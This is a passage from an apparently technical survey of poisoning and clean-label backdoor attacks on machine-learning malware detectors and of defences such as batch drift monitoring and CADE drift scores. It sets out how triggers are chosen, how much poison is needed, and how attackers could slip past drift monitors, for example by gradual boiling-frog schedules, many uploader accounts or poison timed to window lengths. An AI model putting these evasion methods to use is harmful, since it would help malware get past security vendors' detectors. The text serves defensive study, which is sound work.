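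### Fractions and absolute counts

Studies of poisoning usually report the poison rate, but the attacker's work depends on how many files that rate requires. A rate of 0.5% means 500 files in a training set of 100,000 and 50,000 in a set of ten million. Whether the attacker needs a certain rate or a certain number of files depends on how the model learns.

In the example with one feature, every clean benign sample counteracts the poison. With 1,000 clean benign samples instead of 100, the attacker needs 667 planted files rather than 67. A model that gives each file the label of the most similar training sample is at the other extreme. A single harmless file can protect the target if it is closer to the target than any malicious sample is, and a larger training set helps the defender only if it includes a malicious sample that is closer still. Boosted trees fall between these extremes, because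 the samples in a leaf determine its value but the whole training set influences which leaves exist.

Attacks on a single file have needed very little poison. StingRay used an average of 77 apps, about 0.09% of the Android training set, and as few as five copies could be enough in the TikTok test by Lan and colleagues. The attacks on SpamBayes and on the detector of altered malware used larger shares, 1% and 0.5%, but they affected whole categories of messages or files.

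To find out whether the poison rate or the number of poison samples matters, researchers would have to add clean data while keeping that number fixed. Košťál and Jureček varied the poison rate but not the amount of clean data within each dataset, and Suciu and colleagues set their limit of 425 apps for a single training set. An attack like StingRay against a vendor with ten million training apps might therefore need about 77 planted apps if the number matters, or about 9,000 if the rate does.

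## Clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers

StingRay gets one chosen file past a detector, whereas a backdoor can do the same for any malware that carries its trigger. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker plants the trigger only in harmless files. Severi and colleagues built such backdoors for classifiers of Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps.

### Choosing a trigger with SHAP values

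A trigger works best when it uses features that strongly influence the model. Severi and colleagues find them with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides a model's score for a file among the file's features. A feature's SHAP value is the average change in the expected score when that feature's value becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. The values add up to the file's score:

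s = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the model's average score, M is the number of features, and each remaining φ is one feature's SHAP value. Positive values move the score towards "malicious" and negative values move it towards "benign".

The invented model has two trees, one testing for compression and the other for a digital signature. Its average score over the training files is about 0. A signed, compressed installer has SHAP values of 1.2 for compression and −1.36 for the signature, which add up to its score of −0.16. The calculation is simple because each tree tests only one feature. If a tree tests several, the effect of one depends on the others, so SHAP averages over the different orders in which the features can be added.

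An attacker can add up a feature's SHAP values over many files to estimate how much it matters to the model and in which direction it usually pushes. Severi and colleagues use these totals to build two types of trigger:

- An independent trigger takes the most influential features and gives each one a value that is rare or that barely pushes the model either way. A few planted files can then determine what the model learns about that value. After three or four features, no real file has the same combination.
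- A combined trigger uses values that already push towards "benign" and occur together in real benign files. Hundreds or thousands of ordinary files may share the whole combination, even with 32 features.

### Why a tree learns the trigger

Suppose a training set has 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files, and one feature is a version number stored in each file's header. Only four files have version 38, two malicious and two benign. A tree could isolate these files by testing for versions above 37 and below 39, but doing so would not help, because the leaf's value would be 0.

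The attacker now submits 100 harmless files with version 38. The leaf holds 102 benign and 2 malicious files. If every file still has a starting probability of 0.5, the leaf's value is

(2 × 0.5 − 102 × 0.5) / (104 × 0.25) = −1.92.

If a malicious file's other features give it a score of 1.5, its predicted probability of being malicious is 0.82. If the attacker sets its version to 38, the score falls to −0.42 and the probability to 0.40. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 then classifies it as benign.

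Files with other version numbers never reach this leaf. A test set of 10,000 ordinary files would contain about four with version 38, two of them malicious. Even if the poisoned model missed both, its accuracy would fall by only 0.02 percentage points. A trigger made of several values is usually even rarer. When Severi and colleagues attacked boosted trees, accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

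### Success rates without practical limits

Severi and colleagues first assumed an attacker who could change any feature, as long as each new value already occurred in some benign training file. They used the first version of EMBER, with 600,000 labelled training files, so a poison rate of 1% means 6,000 planted files. The table gives the percentage of triggered malware that a clean model caught but the poisoned model classified as benign, averaged over five runs.

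| Model | Trigger | 0.25% poison | 0.5% poison | 1% poison | 2% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Independent, 8 features | 69.1 | 89.9 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Boosted trees | Combined, 8 features | 50.5 | 62.7 | 76.3 | 82.2 |
| Boosted trees | Combined, 16 features | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Neural network | Independent, 16 features | – | 79.0 | 63.2 | 46.2 |
| Neural network | Combined, 16 features | – | 88.3 | 88.9 | 89.4 |
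| Neural network | Combined, 32 features | – | 95.2 | 94.9 | 95.5 |

Larger triggers made the attack more effective against both models. Planting more files helped against the tree-based model but not against the neural network, where the success rate of the independent trigger fell. Severi and colleagues note that trigger size mattered more for the network, but they don't explain the fall.

Independent triggers also often caused the clean neural network to classify harmless files as malicious. Before retraining, a vendor could therefore look for files labeled benign that the network classified as malicious. Combined triggers caused almost no such mismatches.

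The attack worked without access to the vendor's model. A trigger computed on the neural network reduced the boosted trees' accuracy on triggered malware by about 82 points at a 1% poison rate. An attacker with only 20% of the training data came within about 4 points of one with all of it. In both cases, the attacker still knew exactly which features the model used.

### The limit set by working files

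All these results come from editing feature lists, whereas a real attacker needs files that still run. Severi and colleagues found that only 17 of the 2,351 features in the first EMBER version met their requirements. Utomo and colleagues also kept 17 of the 2,381 features in the 2018 version.

Most EMBER features are unsuitable for a trigger because they are hashed, and the attacker can't easily work backwards from chosen hashed values to a working program. Discarding the hashed features left 35, some of which depend on one another. For instance, adding a writable section to a file also raises its total number of sections, so a trigger can't set the two counts independently. Removing features with such conflicts left 17, including version numbers, the file's timestamp, its size, and counts of certain sections and text strings.

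This limit reduced the success rates sharply. At a 1% poison rate, independent triggers got 41% to 44% of the malware past the boosted trees, while combined triggers got only 17% past. Against the neural network, one independent trigger reached 59% and the combined trigger reached 15%. Combined triggers are harder for outlier filters to catch, so the attacker has to choose between a higher success rate and a lower risk of detection. Raising the poison rate to 2% returned success against the boosted trees to about the level that an unrestricted attacker achieved at 1%.

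The results also depended on how much the attacker knew. With only the 17 features, a substitute model and 20% of the training data, an attacker using a combined trigger reduced the trees' accuracy on triggered malware by about 11 points at 1% poison and 40 points at 4%, a rate that requires planting 24,000 files.

The paper is inconsistent about an attacker who can only query the model. It calls this attacker slightly weaker than one with fuller access, but reports that the poisoned trees caught 44.62% of triggered malware in the query-only attack and 55.80% in the attack with fuller access. Those detection rates would make the query-only attacker the stronger of the two.

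#### Testing altered programs in a sandbox

Severi and colleagues then tried to put triggers into 100 benign and 100 malicious real Windows programs, and ran the altered files in a sandbox for two minutes each. They could add the trigger designed for boosted trees to 75 of the benign files, and all 75 still looked benign in the sandbox. Two antivirus products didn't change their verdicts on the altered benign files. This is good evidence that an attacker could supply the planted samples.

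The malware fared worse. Of the 100 malicious files, 93 showed malicious behaviour before any changes, 47 with the trigger for boosted trees, and 44 with the trigger for the neural network. Some files could not be given the trigger because they were already larger than the size it set. Others could be given the trigger but no longer showed malicious behaviour, possibly because the change broke them or because they did nothing within two minutes.

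These losses come on top of the lower success rate. If 47% of malicious files still work with the trigger and 44% of triggered files pass the boosted trees, about 21% of an arbitrary collection would do both, assuming the two are unrelated. The task is easier for a malware author, who can write a new program to fit the trigger and needs only a few that work.

The attack also worked on other formats. For PDFs, Severi and colleagues altered real files with an editing tool and excluded those the tool handled incorrectly. At a 1.5% poisoning rate, 79% of the triggered malicious PDFs got past a random forest. For Android, they only added manifest entries, which should leave the app's functions intact. At a 2% poisoning rate, 57% of triggered malware got past a linear model. They applied the Android trigger to feature lists, so the 57% figure doesn't show how often rebuilt apps would evade the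 model.

### Harmless files that resemble malware

The attacker must also choose which harmless files carry the trigger. In the example with version 38, every planted file started with a 0.5 probability of being malware. Later in training, the existing trees already give most harmless files a low probability, so their benign labels leave little error for a split on the trigger to correct.

Boosted trees choose tests according to how much error they remove. For a leaf that contains *n* planted benign files, all with probability *p* of being malicious, a standard measure of this is roughly

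(np)² / (np(1 − p)) = np / (1 − p).

The result is about 5 for 100 files that the model already considers benign (*p* = 0.05), and 400 for 100 harmless files that look malicious (*p* = 0.8). Training therefore pushes the model much harder to isolate the trigger when the planted files resemble malware.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed planting triggers in benign files that resemble malware. Utomo and colleagues tested the idea in their 2026 study of trigger values, using boosted trees and a 1% poisoning rate and working only with feature lists. When they planted triggers of Severi's types in random benign files, as in the original attack, 47% to 78% of attacks succeeded on EMBER 2018, but only 7% to 16% on the newer EMBER 2024. When they used benign files that resembled malware instead, 72% to 99% succeeded across the two datasets.

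Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, tested a related approach on real Windows files. They made harmless files that resembled malware instead of looking for existing ones. They added bytes to harmless programs and queried the detector repeatedly to find bytes that raised the program's malware score. They targeted two neural networks that read a file's raw bytes, so the 17-feature limit didn't apply. The vendor in this scenario updates an existing model with new files instead of training it from scratch.

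| Planted files, at 1% poison | MalConv | MalConvGCG |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless files with a trigger only | 5% | 10% |
| Harmless files made to resemble malware, with a trigger | 65–73% | 14% |

These are averages over five runs, and the range covers two ways of adding the bytes. Xin and colleagues say their method exceeds 90% on MalConv at this poison rate, but neither average does, and individual runs varied widely. On MalConvGCG, the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. They got success rates above 99% on that model by combining their method with another published trigger design, which had reached 65% on its own. They do not report how much those figures varied between runs.

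Random extra bytes brought no clear improvement, so the gain came from making the files look malicious to the detector. However, they rarely looked malicious to antivirus engines. Xin and colleagues uploaded 100 samples to VirusTotal for each way of adding bytes, and only 1% received five or more detections. When they built the extra bytes from pieces of real malware, 97% received that many, and most of those files would have lost their benign labels.

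They also checked that 1,000 altered files of each type had a valid structure, but did not run them, reasoning that their changes preserve the program's functions. This is plausible because the changes leave the program's code alone, but the sandbox results from Severi and colleagues show why a valid structure is weaker evidence than a successful run. The attack also requires the detector's exact scores before the update, so a vendor can make it harder by showing only a verdict.

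### Instance poisoning

An attacker may care about only one malicious program. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) began by trying to hide entire malware families without a trigger. Poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the boosted trees' average detection of a known family from 95% to 47%, but it also reduced overall accuracy from 98% to 95%, which a vendor would probably notice.

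They then used a trigger to hide a single malicious file. The trigger was three extra sections that the file doesn't use when it runs. They added the same sections to the benign files most similar to the target, then retrained the model. They repeated this for 100 files from each of 234 families in EMBER 2018, increasing the poison rate until detection fell far enough.

| Remaining detection rate | Poison rate, boosted trees | Poison rate, neural network |
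|---|---|---|
| At most 50% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| At most 20% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |

Even at the highest poison rates, overall accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. But 8.7% of EMBER's labelled training set is about 52,000 files, which is a lot to poison in order to hide one file. Shapira and colleagues estimate that complete success against a commercial detector would take a few million files. They suggest that an attacker could spread the uploads over a botnet or hide the trigger in a popular code library, so that other developers' programs would carry it. An attacker who used a library could not choose which benign files carried the trigger, and the attack was less effective when those files were chosen at random.

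The claim that this attack affects only one file also needs more support. Shapira and colleagues showed that the poisoned model still recognised other malware, but that malware lacked the three extra sections. They didn't test whether other malicious files with the same sections would evade detection. After the attack by Severi and colleagues, the model can also still detect malware that lacks the trigger, so the two attacks may differ less than the name "instance poisoning" suggests.

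Shapira and colleagues also report that their attack outperforms Severi's by 16% at a 4% poison rate when the attacker can't freely change features. They do not say which of Severi's attackers they mean. The 4% rate matches the attacker with a substitute model and a fifth of the data, who reached about 40%. The better-informed attacker, also restricted to 17 features, reached 44% at a 1% poison rate.

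To test the attack on real malware, the researchers added the sections to several copies of WannaCry, a ransomware program that spreads between computers. At a poisoning rate of 8%, the model classified all of them as benign. The copies were real files, but the paper reports no sandbox run to show that they still worked. The planted benign samples probably existed only as EMBER feature lists.

### Jigsaw Puzzle

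Malware authors have little reason to protect other people's malware. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes a backdoor designed to work only for the attacker's own malware family. It needs two pieces, hence the name: the trigger and the features that members of the family already share. Other malware with the trigger should still be detected.

The narrower aim is meant to make the backdoor harder to find. Yang and colleagues tested Severi's combined trigger against MNTD, a method that trains thousands of clean and backdoored models and learns to tell them apart. MNTD detected models with Severi's backdoor at an area under the curve of 0.919, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Those models had a 4% poison rate, which may have made them easier to detect.

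Jigsaw Puzzle chooses the trigger by minimising a sum of four penalties:

λ₁L(own family → benign) + λ₂L(other malware → malicious) + λ₃L(benign apps → benign) + λ₄(trigger size)

Each L measures how far the model is from giving triggered apps of that type the label the attacker wants, and each λ sets the weight of that aim. The best trigger depends on the poisoned model, which depends on the trigger, so the attacker alternates between improving the trigger and retraining a private copy of the model. The attacker then puts the finished trigger into randomly chosen benign apps and submits them.

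Yang and colleagues tested this on 149,534 Android apps from AndroZoo, with a neural network as the target. They planted about 100 poisoned apps, or 0.1% of the training set. Each pair of figures in the table shows the percentage of apps with the trigger that passed as benign, first in the attacker's own malware family and then among other malware. The table includes only apps that the clean model detected.

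| Attacker's family | Trigger in feature lists: own family / other malware | Trigger built from app code: own family / other malware |
|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9 / 23.4 | 92.5 / 13.3 |
| Leadbolt | 92.7 / 8.7 | 79.1 / 4.1 |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4 / 50.0 | 92.0 / 41.8 |
| Cussul | 91.6 / 66.3 | – |
| Airpush | 74.2 / 12.3 | – |

Performance on ordinary apps hardly changed. The backdoor was more selective for some malware families than others. Cussul shares many features with other malware, so a trigger that protects it also protects much of that other malware. Airpush apps have many features that the model associates with malware, and a small trigger often couldn't outweigh them. Yang and colleagues raised the backdoor's success rate on Airpush to 91% by giving more weight to protecting that family, but the rate for other malware rose from 12% to 42%.

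MNTD did little better than guessing against the three families in the upper part of the table, with areas under the curve between 0.51 and 0.56. It reached 0.96 against a backdoor that protected all Android malware. Yang and colleagues report that even the poorly selective Cussul backdoor evaded MNTD. Some of this evasion may be due to the low poison rate rather than selectivity, since only 0.1% to 0.2% of the Jigsaw Puzzle models' training data was poisoned.

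Having older malware from the attacker's family gives a vendor only limited protection. When Yang and colleagues added about two thirds of the family's apps to the training data, correctly labelled as malicious, the attack still succeeded 88% to nearly 100% of the time. Limiting the attacker's data sometimes helped more. When the attacker had only 10% of the training set, the success rate fell to 49% for Tencentprotect but stayed at 95% for Mobisec.

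The last column of the table comes from triggers that an attacker could build into an app. Yang and colleagues extracted pieces of working code from benign apps and matched each piece to the features it produces. They found suitable code for 2,171 of the model's 10,000 features, a much wider choice than the 17 in EMBER. A piece of code often changes other features too, and the results include these side effects. The percentages measure only how the classifier labelled the apps, not whether each altered app still did everything the original did.

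The attack needed a far smaller share of the training data than instance poisoning, but the two studies differ in file format, features and model, so the gap can't be attributed to the trigger alone. Yang and colleagues also split their apps into training and test sets at random rather than by date. The attacker's malware family may change between retrainings, and a trigger fitted to older versions could then work less well.

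## Monitoring feature drift in incoming batches

The files that plant a backdoor may each look ordinary, but they share the trigger's values, so together they can make a batch of new training data differ from earlier batches. A vendor can check for this before training, without knowing the trigger. But a small amount of poison changes most batch statistics very little, and ordinary drift often changes them more.

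### What can change in a batch

A batch can differ from earlier data in its inputs, in its mix of labels, or in the relation between the two. If *x* stands for a file's features and *y* for its label, these are changes in p(x), p(y) and p(y | x). Bayes' rule connects them:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

*Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) uses this rule to show that the relation can change even if malware and benign software both stay the same. If half of all malware and 5% of benign files are packed, a packed file has a 53% chance of being malicious when malware makes up 10% of a batch, and a 71% chance when it makes up 20%.

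Researchers call a change in the relation between inputs and labels real drift, and a change in the inputs alone virtual drift. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) also distinguishes global drift, which affects all the data, from local drift, which affects only some regions or classes.

A clean-label backdoor causes a very local drift. For example, a version number might appear in 0.1% of files and be equally common in malware and benign software. A normal batch of 100,000 files, half of them benign, then contains about 100 files with that version. If an attacker supplies 1,000 of the 100,000 files, all harmless and all with that version, the batch contains about 1,099 such files, and 95% of them are benign instead of 50%. But the benign share of the whole batch rises only from 50% to 50.5%.

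Many drift detectors monitor the classifier's error rate instead of the data. They are a poor fit here because reliable malware labels arrive late, as Kalný, Jureček and Stamp point out in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026). Even if labels arrived promptly, the error rate would barely change, since the current model already classifies most harmless files correctly. It would rise noticeably only if the attacker planted many harmless files that resemble malware.

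### Comparing a batch with a reference window

The vendor compares each incoming batch with a reference window, which is a set of older files such as last month's batch or the current model's training data. For each feature, it compares how often each value occurs in the two sets. It can repeat the comparison for each source, such as an uploader's account or a partner company, and for each label. Counts by source are available immediately, but the vendor can't count by label until the antivirus verdicts settle.

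#### Population stability index

Banks use the population stability index to check whether loan applicants still resemble the customers on whom they built a scoring model. It divides a feature's values into groups. If q_j is group j's share of the reference and P_j its share of the new batch, the index is

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) ln(P_j / q_j).

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, trace the customary warning levels to an author named Lewis. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. These levels take no account of the number of files or groups.

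The index is infinite if a group appears in one set but not the other, so a new value stands out. The attack described by Severi and colleagues would not produce an infinite index, because it used only values that already occurred in benign training files.

#### Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_new(v) − F_ref(v)|,

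where F(v) is the share of files whose value is *v* or less. If poison makes up 1% of a batch and the other files haven't changed, D cannot exceed 0.01, however strange the planted values are.

With enough files, a statistical test can detect a gap this small, but it will also detect harmless ones. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. The p-value is 0.15%, which would normally count as strong evidence of change, but they consider the change too small to matter. The benign share of the poisoned batch also rises by half a percentage point. A vendor who acted on every change of this size would rarely be able to retrain.

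Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer note in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) that testing one feature at a time also misses changes in how features occur together. Suppose two yes-or-no features are independent, and each is true for half of the files. If the two always agree in the new batch but each is still true for half of the files, neither feature's test shows a change.

#### Maximum mean discrepancy

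Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole feature lists. It uses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two files, typically from 1 for identical files down towards 0 for very different ones. Its square is

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

To judge the result, the vendor shuffles the files between the two sets many times and recalculates the value after each shuffle. If few shuffles give a value as high as the original, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

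MMD can detect changes in combinations of features, but it is weak at detecting poison that makes up only a small fraction of a batch. If a fraction ε of the batch is poison and the rest is unchanged, MMD² is ε² times what it would be for a batch made entirely of poison, so 1% poison produces one ten-thousandth of that value. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result also depends on how the vendor represents the files. With unscaled features, for instance, differences in file size could hide a change in a version number.

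### A rare value planted in 1% of a batch

In the example with the version number, the reference share is 0.001. In the new batch it is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.01099,

which is about eleven times higher. With one group for this version and another for all the others, the stability index is

(0.01099 − 0.001) ln(0.01099 / 0.001) + (0.98901 − 0.999) ln(0.98901 / 0.999) ≈ 0.0239 + 0.0001 = 0.024.

This is about a quarter of the customary warning level. The attacker could supply about 2.9% of the batch before the index reached 0.1.

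The result is much worse if the vendor puts the rare version into a broader group, as banks do with incomes. The table compares the two approaches. It also includes two other measures that du Pisanie and colleagues discuss: the weighted effect size they propose and the largest relative change in any group's share.

| Measure | Rare version against all others | Ten groups, each with 10% of the reference files | Warning level |
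|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 0.024 | 0.0009 | 0.1 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | 0.010 | At most 0.009 | Depends on the number of files |
| Weighted effect size | 0.32 | 0.006 | 0.1 |
| Largest relative change | 9.99 | 0.09 | Chosen by the user |

The weighted effect size detects the attack when the files are split into two groups, but this result depends on the grouping. If the rare version keeps its own group and the other files are split into ten equal groups, the effect size falls to 0.004, while the largest relative change stays at 9.99.

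A lower warning level for the stability index would help. du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to find one by simulating many batches from the reference shares, calculating the index for each, and taking the level that only 5% of them exceed. For two groups and 100,000 files, that level is about 0.00004, and the poisoned batch's index is about 600 times higher. But real batches are not random draws from the reference, and many harmless changes would also push the index above this level. A more practical level would be based on how much each feature's index has varied between past batches.

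The largest relative change has a similar problem with very rare values. If a batch is expected to contain one file with a certain value, it will contain three or more about 8% of the time by chance. Across thousands of features, this would produce many false alarms. The vendor can avoid most of them by also requiring a minimum number of extra files, such as 200. The 1,000 planted files would still trigger the alarm.

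### Counting rare values by source and label

Suppose one account uploaded 2,000 of the 100,000 files, including all 1,000 planted ones. At the usual rate of 0.1%, about two of its files should have the rare version, but about 1,001 do. The rate for the other accounts stays close to 0.1%. This gives the vendor a clear alarm and a short list of files to examine.

Counting benign and malicious files separately helps less but makes the change easier to see. The version's share of benign files rises from 0.1% to 2.1%, while its share of malicious files stays the same. The stability index for the benign files is still only 0.06, so the vendor should also look at the relative increase.

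An attacker can defeat the per-account count by uploading one file from each of 1,000 accounts. Korycki and Krawczyk expect poison from several sources to be harder to detect than many samples injected at once. The vendor could respond by counting the different accounts that submitted the rare version, a number that would also rise about elevenfold. Comparing new accounts with established ones might help too, unless the attacker prepared the accounts long in advance.

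Counting single values works much better against independent triggers than against combined ones, because combined triggers use values that are common in benign files. If 20% of files have a value, planting it in 1% of the batch raises its share only to 20.8%. The vendor could count pairs of values instead. The 17 features that Severi and colleagues considered usable in working files form only 136 feature pairs. However, many of the value pairs in a combined trigger may also be common.

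### Two studies of natural drift from 2026

These two studies show how well batch monitoring tracks ordinary changes in malware. Neither includes poisoned data, so they don't show whether monitoring can detect a planted trigger.

#### k-means, one-class SVM and MMD

Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested whether drift detection could reduce retraining. They used 23,190 Android malware samples from five families in the KronoDroid dataset, sorted each family by date and divided it into batches of 50. The classifiers had to tell one family from another, not malware from benign apps.

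They compared three detectors:

- The k-means detector groups the samples of two neighbouring batches into clusters and measures how well separated the clusters are. It reports drift if this measure changes enough from one pair of batches to the next.
- The one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around most samples in a batch. It reports drift if the ratio of samples outside the boundary to samples inside it changes enough in a later batch.
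- The MMD detector tests each batch against the previous one.

The table gives the results for a neural network, averaged over 20 pairings of families. Each detector used a middle setting among those with the best trade-offs between accuracy and retraining.

| Retraining | Average accuracy | Reduction in models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Never, after the first batch | 82.5% | – |
| After every batch | 96.7% | 0% |
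| When k-means reports drift | 94.8% | 58% |
| When the one-class SVM reports drift | 94.9% | 65% |
| When MMD reports drift | 93.8% | 69% |

Berruz Chungata and colleagues consider the one-class SVM the best overall. It also ran fastest, because it needs refitting only after it detects drift, but its lead over k-means in accuracy is too small to mean much. The researchers tuned the classifiers on the test samples and describe the resulting accuracies as an upper bound rather than what a deployed system would achieve.

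The design would be a poor defence against poisoning. If 1% of samples are poisoned, only about every second batch of 50 contains one. The system also responds to drift by retraining on the new data, so poisoned samples that triggered an alarm would enter the model sooner. Korycki and Krawczyk note that an attacker might simulate drift to force the system to adapt to false data.

#### Decision rules across time windows

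Kalný and colleagues monitored the classifier's rules instead of the data. They took the six largest malware families among the Windows programs in EMBER2024, trained a small decision tree in each time window, and extracted its rules. They then measured each feature's weight in the rules and compared these weights between windows. To be useful, this measure would have to predict changes in the tree's accuracy in the next window.

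The best results came from two-month windows, trees that distinguished malware families, and Pearson correlation to measure similarity between feature weights. With these settings, the similarity measure had an average rank correlation of 0.419 with the change in accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The same measure reached 0.329 with RIPPER, another rule-learning method. Transcendent, an existing system that rejects samples unlike the training data, reached 0.230.

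Individual families ranged widely around the average, from 0.09 for Cosmu to 0.81 for Expiro, and each family's figure is uncertain because there were few windows. When the trees had to tell malware from benign files, which is closer to a vendor's task, the strongest average correlation was only −0.224, and its sign varied between families. With two-week windows, the strongest average was weaker still, at 0.109. A vendor that retrains every week gets little warning from drift that becomes visible only over two months.

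The trees used only 10 of EMBER2024's 2,568 features, mainly measures of randomness, properties of file sections and imported libraries. None of the 10 was a version number, timestamp or file size, so a trigger made of those values would not have affected the rules. Kalný and colleagues leave tests with deliberately injected drift to future work.

### Separating an attack from a campaign or a software release

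An alarm shows that a batch has changed but not why. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a similar problem in banking, where a new lender checks everyone's credit history. Every customer then has an extra enquiry on file and looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. A new compiler can have the same effect on software by changing header values in thousands of unrelated programs.

Singh and colleagues distinguish three causes of change in malware, which help in interpreting an alarm:

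- Natural evolution comes from new functions and bug fixes. Successive versions usually remain similar, with occasional large rewrites.
- Environmental evolution comes from new compilers and libraries, often months or years apart.
- Polymorphic evolution comes from tools that pack or encrypt the same program in many different ways.

A compiler update should affect several related features at once, in both malicious and benign programs from many publishers. A new version of a popular program should produce many similar files, often with the same publisher's signature. A malware campaign should mostly add malicious files that resemble one another. In a clean-label attack, otherwise unrelated benign programs suddenly share a few feature values, and the files with those values may come mainly from new or unusual sources.

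None of these signs is conclusive. An attacker can give poisoned files the feature values that a new compiler produces and upload them just after the compiler's release. Korycki and Krawczyk suggest that attacks may be periodic and usually make up a small part of the data, while genuine drift becomes more widespread over time. This difference may help detect a short attack, but a new program with few users would also remain a small part of the data.

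The vendor can also check whether the changed features strongly influence its model. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) describes adversarial drift as dependent on the deployed classifier, whereas most drift detectors assume that drift is independent of it. This check is better at ruling out software releases than at ruling out ordinary evasion, because malware authors have a reason to choose values that influence a malware detector and compiler developers don't.

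Analysts still have to examine the suspicious files, and an attacker can exploit that too. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that fake drift can use up labelling time even if analysts recognise every planted sample. Scores for single samples can help analysts decide which files to examine first, although *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) studies attacks on those scores as well.

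More stable features can reduce false alarms. Singh and colleagues tracked more than 3,500 samples from three malware families over five years. After unpacking the samples, they found almost no drift in the programs' instruction pairs, though they caution that this may not hold for most malware. When a feature is this stable, even a small change deserves attention.

### Gradual poisoning and the choice of reference

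A vendor that compares each batch with the previous one can miss an attack that grows slowly. Suppose it raises an alarm whenever a value's share more than doubles. The attacker starts with a version found in 0.1% of files and increases its share by half each month:

| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of files | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.23% | 0.34% | 0.51% | 0.76% | 1.14% |

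The version ends up more than eleven times as common without triggering an alarm. The Boiling Frog attack, which Rubinstein and colleagues studied on network traffic, works on the same principle. A comparison with the original month would have raised an alarm in month 2. But data also drifts naturally away from a fixed reference, so the alarms become less informative over time.

Hinder and colleagues prove that any detector that compares a current window with a fixed, growing or sliding reference will miss some drift. With two sliding windows of equal length, the detector misses any pattern that repeats once per window. For example, an attacker could supply 2% of the uploads in the first half of every month and none in the second half. Every one-month window would then contain the same amount of poison.

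Hinder and colleagues tested such patterns on artificial streams of 1,000 samples, using MMD and a current window of 100 samples. For a repeating pattern, they recorded the lowest p-value in each of 500 runs. With sliding windows, most of these were between 0.27 and 0.39, far too high for an alarm. A fixed reference of 100 samples also missed the pattern, but a fixed reference of 150 samples and a growing reference both detected it. An attacker would therefore need to know the vendor's window lengths. They also note that these evasions may be numerically unstable.

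Their theory supports using several references at once, because drift then goes unnoticed only if every comparison misses it. A vendor could compare each batch with last month's, with one from the same month a year earlier, and with a fixed set of files that its own staff have vetted. The vetted set matters most against a patient attacker. If the attacker has already poisoned the other references at the same rate as the new batch, the batch will match them all, and only the vetted set can reveal the difference.

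## Drift scores for single samples, and attacks on them

A batch statistic can show that incoming files have changed, but not which files analysts should examine. A drift score measures how much a single file differs from the training data. Vendors can use it to withhold doubtful verdicts and to choose files for analysts or for the next training set. Choosing training files this way can help an attacker, because planted files with high scores are more likely to be included.

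### CADE

Distances between raw feature lists become unreliable when there are thousands of features. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, therefore train a neural network to compress each list into a few numbers (seven in one experiment). The network is an autoencoder, which means that one half compresses the features and the other half rebuilds them. Training also pulls files of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. It minimises

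average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × average of [(1 − y_ij) d_ij² + y_ij max(0, m − d_ij)²].

Here *x* is a file's feature list and *x̂* is its rebuilt version. The distance between the compressed versions of files *i* and *j* is d_ij, and y_ij is 0 if the files belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. A pair from different classes adds to the second term only if d_ij is less than *m*, and λ sets that term's weight.

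CADE then averages the compressed files of each class to find its centre. For a new file at distance d from the centre of a class, the anomaly score is

A = |d − d̃| / MAD, where MAD = b × median of |d_j − d̃|.

The d_j are the distances of the class's training files from the centre, d̃ is their median, and *b* is a constant. Dividing by MAD adjusts for how spread out each class is. The file's drift score is its lowest A over all classes, and CADE treats a score above 3.5 as drift.

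Suppose five training files lie 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 from their centre. The median is 1.0, and with *b* = 1 the MAD is 0.1. A new file at 1.6 scores 6, so it has drifted from this class. A file exactly at the centre scores 10, because the formula also gives high scores to files that are unusually close to the centre. But when CADE ranks drifting files for analysts, it uses the distance to the nearest centre, which would put that file last.

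Yang, Guo and colleagues tested whether CADE could detect a malware family left out of its training data. On eight Android families, it reached an average F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.80 for Transcend, an earlier system, and 0.72 for an ordinary autoencoder. On a security company's Windows malware, CADE trained on 10 families and reached an F1 of 0.95 on 160 new ones. CADE also identifies the features that separate a drifting file from its nearest class, which might help an analyst notice a trigger. But these tests used new malware families and network attacks, so they don't show whether CADE would flag the harmless files that a clean-label attacker plants.

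CADE's autoencoder is separate from the classifier it protects. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) argues that CADE can therefore miss changes that matter to that classifier.

### Transcendent

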